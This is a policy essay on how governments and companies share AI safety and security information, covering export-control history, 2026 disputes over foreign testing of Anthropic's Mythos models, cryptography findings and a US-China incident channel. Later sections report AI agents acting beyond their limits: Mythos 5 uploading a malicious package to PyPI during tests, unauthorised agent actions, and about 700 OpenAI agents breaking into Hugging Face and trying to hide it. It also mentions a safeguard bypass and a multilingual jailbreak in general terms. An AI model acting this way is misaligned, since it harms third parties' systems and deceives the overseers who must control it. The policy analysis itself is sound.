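American agencies disagreed about how much harm this had done. The CIA found in June 1996 that the report contained no significant missile technology. The Defense Department concluded that the review had very likely led the Chinese engineers to the true cause, and in 1997 it called the companies' actions a serious violation of export law. A team from several agencies found in 1998 that the report might have helped China discover the fault sooner. The team worried most that the reviewers had shown Chinese engineers a way of diagnosing failures that they could use to make any rocket or missile more reliable.

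China had developed the early Long March rockets from ballistic missiles, and the same industry built both. In 1999 a committee of the House of Representatives, chaired by Christopher Cox, concluded that the review had helped China make its rockets more reliable and could help its missile programme too. The committee based its argument about missiles on shared engineers and similar guidance systems, but did not identify a missile that China had improved as a result.

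*China* (Kan, 2003), a Congressional Research Service report on the satellite exports, sets out Loral's defence. The company maintained that the Chinese had found the problem alone, that it was "low-tech" because it was a defective solder joint, and that the reviewers had mostly received information from the Chinese side. Loral admitted sending the report before consulting the State Department, against its own policy, but denied passing on any significant technology. Hughes concluded that its employees had made no unauthorised exports. In a 1999 rebuttal, put online by the American scientists' organisation FAS (1999), China also insisted that its scientists had found the cause independently. It argued that the fault was poor welding and had nothing to do with the rocket's design.

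The dates suggest that the review very likely had some influence, because Great Wall had ruled out the follow-up frame and began testing it only after the reviewers pressed the point. The companies and the Chinese government were still probably right that the fault was simple. That is consistent with the review having influence, because the reviewers contributed a good deal of experience in diagnosing failures and very little rocket technology.

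In January 2002, Loral agreed to pay a $14 million fine and spend at least $6 million on complying with export law, without admitting or denying the charges. The Justice Department dropped its criminal investigation. At the end of that year, the State Department accused Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, of 123 violations involving several launches. Kan reports that they settled for $32 million in 2003.

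Congress reacted more quickly. In 1998 it passed a law returning the licensing of commercial satellites to the State Department from March 1999. President Clinton had moved licensing in 1996 to the Commerce Department, which was more sympathetic to exporters. China lost its foreign customers for launches of American-built satellites, and American manufacturers complained for years that the State Department's arms rules were costing them sales to friendly countries too. Most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce rules in 2014 and remain there, but Congress kept the ban on sending satellites to China.

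### Microsoft's early warnings

Microsoft normally publishes fixes for its software on the second Tuesday of each month. Attackers can then study a fix to find the flaw it corrects, and exploit that flaw against customers who have not yet installed the fix. To protect those customers, Microsoft has since 2008 told selected security companies about flaws in advance through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP). According to *Microsoft reportedly cuts China's early access to bug disclosures, PoC exploit code* (2025), these companies typically get the details two weeks early and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Some have also received "proof-of-concept" code, which shows how an attack would work. An antivirus company can run this code to check that its product blocks the attack.

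Until 2025 the members in China received this code too. That May, at a hacking contest in Berlin, a Vietnamese researcher demonstrated a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents, and reported it to the company for a $100,000 prize. Microsoft notified MAPP members about the flaw on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. The attacks began on 7 July, only hours after the last notice according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Probes MAPP Leak After Chinese Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws*. The hackers broke into dozens of companies and government agencies. Microsoft blamed two groups that it linked to China, and Beijing denied any involvement.

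Dustin Childs, who works on security threats at the company that ran the contest, told Reuters that the "likeliest scenario" was that somebody in MAPP had used the information to build the attack. Microsoft investigated. In August a spokesperson confirmed that the company had in July restricted what it gives to members in countries that require them to report flaws to the government, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). Paganini (2025), in *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*, reports that members in China now get a general written description instead of proof-of-concept code.

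The dates of the notices and the new restrictions are well established, but the leak is not. Microsoft has not named a company or published evidence that any member passed the information on. It could have imposed the restrictions as a precaution, though FDD treats them as apparent confirmation that Beijing sends MAPP information to its hackers, and Windows Central infers that Microsoft must have found a leak. The hackers might also have found the flaw on their own, since the contest had shown that SharePoint had a serious one.

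Two earlier cases had raised suspicion. In 2012 Microsoft removed a Chinese member for breaking its non-disclosure agreement. In 2021 hackers used flaws in Microsoft's email software to break into tens of thousands of organisations, and Microsoft reportedly suspected that a Chinese member was involved. Only the 2012 case led to a public finding against a member.

China's reporting duty gave Microsoft a reason to act without proof of a leak. However, the duty's 48-hour deadline applies to the maker of a flawed product, and a Chinese antivirus company does not make SharePoint. The company must still cooperate with China's intelligence services under a 2017 law, and it could hardly refuse them by citing a non-disclosure agreement with Microsoft. The agreement therefore offers limited protection.

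FDD wants other American companies to shut Chinese firms out of such schemes entirely. Microsoft's approach seems better, because its Chinese partners protect many people who use Microsoft products, and those users are safer if the partners know something about a flaw rather than nothing. However, the partners can no longer test their defences against the real attack.

### Huawei and the incident responders

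The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) connects teams that respond to cyberattacks. It was founded in 1990, after a computer worm showed that these teams needed a way to reach one another. In 2019 it had 492 member teams in 92 countries, including teams from governments, universities, and competing companies such as Cisco and Alibaba.

In September 2019 FIRST suspended Huawei. FierceTelecom reports that FIRST acted on legal advice about American export rules and expressed regret, and that its director argued that sanctions should affect incident responders as little as possible. Huawei lost access to the groups where members discuss threats and to an automated system for sharing information about malware. Nobody had accused it of misusing either. CFR (2019), an American foreign policy organisation, attributes the suspension to a lack of legal clarity.

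The temporary licence for Huawei, still in force at the time, allowed some contact about cybersecurity. Evidently its terms were not clear enough for FIRST's lawyers, who had to consider that any member of a large network might say something the licence did not cover. Removing Huawei was the safest response for a volunteer forum.

In August 2020, the government replaced the temporary licence with a narrower, permanent permission for security research and the disclosure of flaws. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) describes the public comments that persuaded the government. Companies had pointed out that millions of people, some in rural America, still used Huawei equipment, and that nobody could keep it secure without talking to Huawei. The Trump administration accepted this, even though it was trying to drive Huawei out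 of the world's telephone networks. A similar permission for AI incidents would be most useful if the government wrote it before an incident, so that companies' lawyers had time to read it.

### Why the useful details are hard to share

An antivirus company wants the working attack because a general description doesn't show whether its product can stop it, and a hacker wants it to avoid having to write one. Great Wall needed to know where else to look for the fault, and the Pentagon worried about it getting that same information. In both cases, removing the sensitive part would have made the material much less useful.

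The same is likely to be true of AI. Suppose an American developer finds that its model gives dangerous answers when a user spreads a request over several languages. If it tells Chinese developers only this, they will know roughly what to look for. If it sends them the exact prompts, they can test their own models the same afternoon, but anyone who obtains the prompts can also use them against the American model. An explanation of why the safeguards failed would be the most useful for repairing other models, but it might also reveal how the developer trains its own.

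Companies may reveal more than they intend even when they withhold all of this. Loral's manager thought the engineers could safely accept or reject the Chinese conclusions, but a listener who hears an expert reject an explanation learns to look elsewhere. If a Chinese tester asked an American engineer whether a failure came from the training data and the engineer said no, the tester would have reason to rule out that cause without seeing a document.

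Delaying the release of sensitive details can solve part of the problem. The SharePoint attack code was most dangerous before customers had installed the fix. The developer of a closed model can usually repair it for everyone at once on its own servers, so it could send foreign developers a general warning immediately and the exact prompts after the repair. That repair would not protect foreign models with the same weakness, so their developers would need time to make repairs too. Delay would work badly for open-weight models, because people can go on running the old version for years. It would not have helped with the Long March review, because a good method of finding faults is just as valuable after the rocket has been fixed.

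## Who decides which foreign governments can test a company's model?

A foreign tester who only sends questions to a model over the internet avoids most of the export rules, but still needs someone to grant access. In 2026 Anthropic offered the European Union its strongest hacking model, and European officials waited more than three months to use it. In September, Anthropic left Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) out of its pre-release tests for the first time. The US government also had a say in both cases, sometimes by legal order and sometimes only by request.

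### Anthropic picks its partners

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but did not put it on general sale because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, through a scheme called Project Glasswing, it let a limited group of organisations use Mythos to repair important software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic chose the members and controlled their access by contract. Most early members were American, and Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* mentions government agencies, companies and several banks.

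AISI was an exception among foreign government bodies. It has no legal power to demand a model, so it relies on voluntary agreements with developers. A week after the announcement, the UK government warned business leaders that AISI had found Mythos substantially better at cyberattacks than any model it had assessed before. AISI also estimated that the abilities of the most advanced models were doubling every four months, down from its earlier estimate of eight.

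The EU had no such arrangement. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament called for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to get access, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Officials from the European Commission, the EU's executive, went to San Francisco at the end of the month to ask for it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026), citing unnamed people, reports that Anthropic told the Commission the following weekend that ENISA could join Project Glasswing.

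This was only an offer, and an ENISA official confirmed that the agency could not yet use the model, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reports that the two sides still had to agree on how the EU would keep its access secure, and The Next Web adds that they had not decided whether ENISA would pay commercial rates. Heise, citing the Financial Times, reports that they were also discussing how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems. That last question would be even harder for a rival state, because an agency that uses a model on an American company's servers to search its own systems for security flaws may reveal those flaws to the company.

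### The order of 12 June

A Trump administration executive order of 2 June invites developers to give federal officials new models with advanced hacking abilities up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing of new models, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*. Ten days later, the Commerce Department required a licence for two new models.

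Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were versions of one model, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government and AISI had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

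On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both versions for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Gold's *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* cites an Axios report that the company would need a licence to export either version or transfer it within the country. The order also covered deemed exports, so Anthropic's foreign employees lost access. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone.

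The letter did not explain the security concern in detail, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and found that they could do them too. If this is right, the order denied foreigners a capability that a Chinese model already had. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, though it adds that researchers at CAISI, the American institute, tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

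Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but it wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence. The order arrived without details and took effect at once, so the company and its foreign partners had little basis for planning.

Allies got no exemption. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that the British prime minister's office asked for one and was told there was "zero chance", but gives no source for the exchange. It also reports that the EU opened talks with the White House because Anthropic could no longer give ENISA what it had offered. In the House of Lords on 16 June, a minister confirmed that AISI had tested both versions before their release, but would not discuss American export decisions (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The minister said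 the government was "in touch" with Washington and monitoring the situation.

### Americans get Mythos back first

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). In practice these were American organisations. Four days later Lutnick withdrew the export controls altogether, and Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the announcement that neither Mythos 5 nor Fable 5 needed an export licence any longer. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with an extra filter that Anthropic had trained to block the technique in Amazon's report.

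Foreign organisations still had to wait for Mythos 5. Anthropic said it was continuing to "coordinate with the government" to extend access to its other partners, at home and abroad. From the end of June, no export order prevented Anthropic from giving ENISA the model, but ENISA did not get it until about September. Part of the delay may have been ordinary negotiation over terms, but the company was evidently still consulting Washington about foreign partners when the law no longer required it.

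Anthropic also committed that day to give US government officials earlier access to important models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious ways to bypass those safeguards, and supply staff and computing power for joint research. The company hoped that these commitments might become a template for global coordination, but it did not offer the same terms to any other government.

OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, accepted limits without an export order of its own. In late June, at the administration's request, it restricted the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the US government had approved. By July the White House was considering a decisive role in choosing who joined schemes such as Project Glasswing, according to reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which retells a CNBC report. A White House official denied that the government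 approves or rejects releases, and told CNBC that cooperation was voluntary and companies still decided. This was formally true, but a company that had just lost its best products for more than two weeks, or had watched a competitor lose them, would think hard before refusing a request.

### Britain loses its early look

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and AISI did not get to test it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had the model. Anthropic announced that only a set of American organisations could use it and that it was working with the US government to widen access as soon as possible. British officials told the Financial Times that they saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology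 companies, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

About three weeks later, Politico reported a different explanation from anonymous sources, who said the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes an unnamed senior official who told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Both companies had released new models on 22 September. Anthropic declined to comment on the report, according to enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, and neither OpenAI nor the White House replied immediately.

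The official's claim fits the executive order, which puts American testers ahead of "other trusted partners". It fits less well with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI let AISI test before releasing it on 3 September, though American testers may have finished first. Given Anthropic's remark about working with the government, it seems likely that Washington's wishes also explain the exclusion from Mythos 5.1, but neither the company nor the White House has confirmed this.

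In October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* cites a Telegraph report that the White House had reversed its position after Narayan lobbied it. Narayan did not describe it as a reversal, but credited "the conversations we've had" with the US government. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that he did not name every model AISI was testing, and that he said a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

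### What ENISA was given

On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. ENISA could use the model only for defensive purposes and did not have the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. ENISA was also testing GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had provided within about a week of its release.

Defensive use means looking for flaws so that somebody can fix them, as a bank or a software company does in Project Glasswing. This is valuable, but it is not obvious that such testing would help a regulator decide whether a model is safe to sell. The Next Web points out that neither the Commission nor Anthropic disclosed the exact configuration, so outsiders cannot tell which safeguards were active when ENISA ran its tests.

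To make the next negotiation easier, ENISA and the European Commission are working on a plan for access to advanced models, including a secure testing platform that the Commission expects to be ready by the end of 2026. The platform would address the worry about security on the European side, but the US government could still object.

### Did legal powers get Europe more than goodwill got Britain?

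Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Article 92 lets it request access to a model when a company's documents are not enough, or when it wants to investigate a serious risk, and it can fine a company that refuses. The Next Web treats ENISA's access as one of the first uses of the Commission's enforcement powers, but cites Article 55, which sets duties for developers, such as testing their own models and reporting serious incidents.

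No public evidence shows that the Commission used this power to get Mythos. Anthropic made its offer two months before the power took effect, and a spokesperson attributed the final agreement to "constructive collaboration". The power belongs to the Commission's AI Office, not ENISA. The prospect of enforcement may have encouraged Anthropic to finish the negotiations, but The Next Web notes that the Commission has not said whether pressure made any difference.

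| Model | AISI (voluntary agreements) | ENISA (EU law in the background) |
|---|---|---|
| First Mythos, April | Had results about a week after the announcement | Had no access |
| Mythos 5, 9 June | Tested it before release | Had access by 10 September, for defensive use |
| Mythos 5.1, 1 September | Had no access at release | Had no access as of 10 September |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Tested it before release | Had access about a week after release |

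Up to that point, Britain had gained more access through goodwill than the EU had through law. AISI saw three of the four models earlier than the EU did, and neither had access to the fourth. The comparison is not quite fair, because the AI Act's powers were new and AISI had spent years building relationships and testing skills. It may change once the Commission has made a formal demand.

Even then, the law would have gaps, because the AI Act applies to models that companies place on the EU market, and Anthropic has never put Mythos on general sale. According to IAPP, the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told the European Parliament in May that Anthropic would come under the office's jurisdiction in order to operate in the EU, but she spoke of "if and when" the company released Mythos to the public. The Commission might get further by asking to examine Fable 5, which is the same underlying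 model and is on sale in Europe.

The problem is more serious if the US government forbids what the EU demands. Anthropic would then have to break American law, pay a European fine or withdraw the model from Europe. Its response in June suggests that it would obey the US government, which has jurisdiction over its staff, offices and American customers. A European fine could make American officials reconsider, since it would hurt an American company, but they might equally treat it as a hostile act in a trade dispute.

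Goodwill has a different weakness. A company can withdraw it overnight without breaking a promise, and it gives the tester no say over what happens after the tests. In the Lords debate, one member said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards before the launch and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The member wanted AISI to have a legal power to delay or prevent a release. The minister confirmed that AISI had done the tests, but did not address the claim about the safeguards and preferred to rely on Britain's existing regulators. Such a power would give AISI more influence over sales in Britain, but it would not have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not selling there.

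### Reasons for going first and for sharing

The US government wants to test models before foreign governments do. A model that finds flaws in software could find them in American hospitals, banks and government departments, so the government wants time to fix its own systems before anyone abroad has the model. Giving more organisations access also creates more opportunities for somebody to steal or misuse it. These are good reasons for caution, but a general preference for American testers doesn't justify making AISI wait until they have finished. AISI could test the same model in parallel, as it did with Fable 5, and might find a problem that the Americans missed.

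Defence may not be the only motive. The deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones, wants "access to all the models", according to ExecutiveGov. Under a separate directive from June, American agencies must get the most capable models to their national security staff quickly. A head start in finding software flaws helps with spying as well as with fixing the flaws, and foreign governments know this.

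The strongest argument for letting allies test a model is that they face the same dangers. British and American hospitals use much of the same software, so a flaw that Mythos finds in it affects both. Allies can be at risk even before a company releases a model. In September, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had reached the open internet during badly configured tests, and that Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library used by programmers around the world. Models under test had also reportedly targeted an Australian government website. These incidents weaken the case for withholding a model from allies until American testers have finished, because the model may reach systems abroad during testing.

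Companies have reasons both to welcome and to avoid testing by a foreign government. AISI supplies expert testing, and a good result from an independent government body helps to reassure customers. But AISI also publishes some of its findings. It had recently reported on Mythos 5 agents taking unauthorised actions, which was awkward for Anthropic as it prepared to sell shares, though there is no evidence that this influenced the decision about Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's dependence on Washington is easier to document. The Defense Department had declared it a supply-chain risk in March after a disagreement over limits on military uses, and the June order then cut off hundreds of millions of people from its newest products. Anthropic therefore has more to lose by displeasing the White House than the British government.

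### The accusation of copying

The United States has a further reason to keep Chinese testers away from its models. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build a competing model.

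Two months earlier, Chinese officials had defended distillation in talks as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). That defense does not answer the complaint about breaking the companies' terms. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

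The accusation bears on testing because a tester also collects a model's answers. But a safety test needs far fewer of them. The institutes' joint test of AI agents used about 1,500 tasks, and a developer could limit a foreign tester to a similar number and monitor its questions. The quality of the answers is a harder problem, because a tester who works with some safeguards turned off, as CAISI has done, sees answers that no ordinary customer can get. A few hundred answers about how to break into a particular kind of system could be worth more to a rival than a million ordinary ones.

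### The weaknesses in cryptography

So far the dispute has been about access to models. The same question arises when an American company discovers something with its own model, because the company must decide which governments to tell.

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so an ordinary software update cannot fix them. The remedy is to move to newer "post-quantum" methods, which rest on different mathematics and are designed to resist future quantum computers. Both companies said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public, but they now plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

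The companies promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. The statement mentions no other government. American agencies may have briefed allies privately, but outsiders cannot tell whether they did or how long the US government knew before its allies.

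On 2 December the NSA warned the rest of the world that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in current use, and urged organisations to change systems. Eight large American companies backed the call, according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. The head of one of them, Cloudflare, said publicly that the company had been briefed and could not yet share all the details. The NSA also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. Every country's messages face this risk, and a foreign government may well wonder whether the NSA is collecting its messages too.

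Anthropic handled a less dangerous discovery differently. In November it privately showed several cryptographers a new theoretical attack on lattice problems, the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards. It then published the work, and a group of outside experts found that the attack did not break any standard in use (Knodel 2026, *How to Respond*). The company was willing to involve outsiders when the results posed no practical threat, but the findings that other countries most needed to check stayed with the companies and the US government.

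This kind of secrecy is hard to maintain completely. According to thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256, a widely used cryptographic standard. Foreign mathematicians could start wondering about P-256 from that announcement, without seeing the findings.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, favours disclosing cryptographic discoveries carefully but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that the discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). She wrote this that week, just after The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Both companies cite her argument in defence of their own testing, and their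 statement announced no pause. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likens the arrangement in some ways to a secret regulatory regime.

Goldwasser's premise also supports telling other governments. If Chinese or European researchers are likely to find the same weaknesses, the details can be kept from their governments only for a limited time, and those countries' hospitals and banks remain exposed in the meantime. But an attacker could use the details immediately, while moving a country's computers to new cryptography takes years. The public warning was a reasonable compromise because a ministry in Beijing or Brussels can follow the advice without seeing the attack, although it has to trust an agency that spies on it about how urgent the move is.

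### What a rival could expect

Britain had about as good a claim to test American models as any foreign government. It is a close ally, coordinates the Network of institutes that includes the United States, and has no major AI developer of its own to benefit from what AISI learns. It still went without a model that American organisations were already using, and its minister had to lobby Washington to restore its access to new ones. The EU, despite its large market and new law, got an older version, late and for limited purposes.

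China has weaker grounds to expect access. It is not a US ally, and it lacks the EU's commercial leverage because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China. The American fear that a foreign tester might misuse or copy a model is also much stronger in China's case, whether or not the fear is justified for a particular Chinese institute.

China could offer American testers early access to its companies' unreleased models in return for access to American ones, which neither Britain nor the EU could match. The offer would have limited value now because CAISI can already download many of the best Chinese models and test them without asking. It would become more attractive if Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights. Until then, a rival can more realistically expect the same warning and advice that the whole world received on 2 December, without the evidence behind them.

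## Can the United States and China warn each other of AI incidents without a treaty?

A government can warn a rival about a danger without showing it the evidence. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed, without signing a treaty, to set up a channel for such warnings about AI. Ten weeks later they had not publicly explained how the channel would work.

### What the two governments agreed

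When Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to restart formal talks on AI. American and Chinese officials had last held such talks in May 2024, under President Biden, according to Xiao's *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a Chinese spokesperson who confirmed the decision but gave no date or agenda. Both governments were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI, as South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that month that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from such groups, according to GCSP.

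On 20 September, Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier in charge of economic policy, in New York. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that Bessent told journalists the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. Bessent did not say how the system would work. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the two countries' first dialogue on AI and placed it under their existing trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

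After Trump and Xi met in Washington, each government published its own account. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which would next meet by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's foreign ministry described a communication mechanism for AI-related incidents and a dialogue in November. The one-page Chinese statement was light on details, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report on ABC News.

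According to the White House, the two sides had also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", though Chinese officials still call it AI. The difference is probably harmless, because the Trump administration uses its term for the technology in general. It matters more that nobody has settled which incidents are serious enough to report. Bessent first spoke of threats to national security, the two September statements set no threshold, and in November Bessent spoke of "serious incidents". A chatbot that gave thousands of people bad medical advice might count as a serious incident but not as a threat to national security.

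Bessent gave a fuller account in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. This would be purely technical cooperation on pre-release testing between the two countries that matter most. "Best practices" could mean a useful account of how each side tests for dangerous abilities, or only slides that both have already published.

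The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", a promise that goes beyond the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* did not find the promise in any written statement from the talks, so the evidence for it is Bessent's account, and its scope depends on how each military defines "major".

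### Did the November dialogue take place?

United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan, reported that the next AI dialogue would be on 27 November and that officials had been settling the agenda and participants. It named no source for the date. By 5 December neither government appeared to have announced that the meeting had happened. Officials may have met quietly or postponed the meeting until Trump and Xi see each other again in Miami. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* expected the two leaders to meet there in December.

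Relations were getting worse around that date. On 1 December, China's commerce ministry objected to new American limits on renting computing power abroad and to US Treasury sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'* (2026). Bessent, who leads the AI dialogue for the United States, also runs the Treasury, which imposes the sanctions. The dialogue is also part of the trade talks, and the two countries' trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. If the truce collapses, the AI dialogue could easily end too.

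According to Asia Times (2026), some Chinese commentators doubted American motives from the start, arguing that Washington wanted talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand in AI. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion piece for the Chinese magazine Caixin, Abiri (2026) proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

### What a notification system has to settle

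Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that the channel would need designated contact points, a way of classifying incidents, and procedures for emergencies. Sun thinks the two governments can set these up before they trust each other, since they only have to recognise that they are vulnerable to the same things. This seems right for a short warning, but less obviously so for the details that would make a warning useful.

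The two sides first need to define an incident. California's law on advanced AI requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. If an AI system broke into a foreign company and hurt nobody, the developer might not have to report it unless the system had also deceived the developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. GCSP suggests a broader list that includes any theft of weights and any autonomous cyberattack that causes harm. For a channel between rivals, a simpler test might be whether the incident has harmed the other country or could do so soon. This would leave out most domestic accidents, which neither government wants to discuss.

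American and Chinese experts have already done some work on vocabulary. Since October 2019, Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held 14 unofficial dialogues on AI and security, and each has published three reports on the meaning of AI terms, according to *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, 2026). The officials could start from these reports instead of defining the terms from scratch.

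Another problem is that a government can pass on only what it knows, and the developer will usually know far more. Lim and Kok point out that the private sector has no part in the proposed system. Unless American and Chinese companies have to tell their own governments about incidents abroad, the channel may go unused because officials haven't heard about them.

Existing deadlines for reporting incidents vary widely. New York's law allows about 72 hours, which GCSP proposes as a common standard. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. China's cybersecurity rules give most network operators four hours to report a fairly serious incident to the authorities. Seventy-two hours is too long to wait during an ongoing attack, but finding the cause takes more than four. Sending a brief message at once and a fuller one later would address both problems.

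Each government also has to decide who will receive warnings. Both have technical teams that respond to cyberattacks at any hour, whereas a finance ministry is closed at night. These teams can block an attack but can't assure anyone that it wasn't deliberate, so a serious warning probably has to reach a political office as well.

The hardest question may be what a country is allowed to do with a warning it receives. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, favours dialogue because it lets the United States learn about China's successes and failures with AI. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that she asked how else Americans would understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Her argument is a good one for persuading sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Chinese officials good reason to send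 as little as possible. The two sides could promise to use warnings only for defence, but neither could check whether the other kept the promise.

### If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents, acting autonomously, broke into Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open-weight models. Lim and Kok call such incidents unprecedented, and their newspaper reported that the agents had tried to hide what they did. Both companies were American, so no foreign government had to wonder whether it was under attack.

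If the agents had instead broken into ModelScope, a similar site run by the Chinese company Alibaba, ModelScope's engineers might well have noticed first. They would have seen a large, fast and skilful intrusion without being able to tell whether spies, criminals or a runaway program was behind it. OpenAI would have had records of what its agents did, but those would have been no help until someone read them. Under the four-hour rule, the Chinese authorities could have known about the attack that afternoon, while American officials might not have known until OpenAI called them.

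The first message would therefore probably have been a question from Beijing. This is awkward for a system designed around warnings, because the American official who answered would have had to find out which company, if any, was responsible, while Chinese officials considered whether the NSA was to blame.

The most valuable reply would have been a short one saying that the agents belonged to an American company, that nobody had ordered them to attack, and whether the company had stopped them. It would have revealed almost nothing about how the model works. But a government that had ordered the attack would send the same reply, so Chinese officials would want some evidence. The best evidence would be OpenAI's own records, which would also show what the model could do, what instructions it had received and how it had escaped control.

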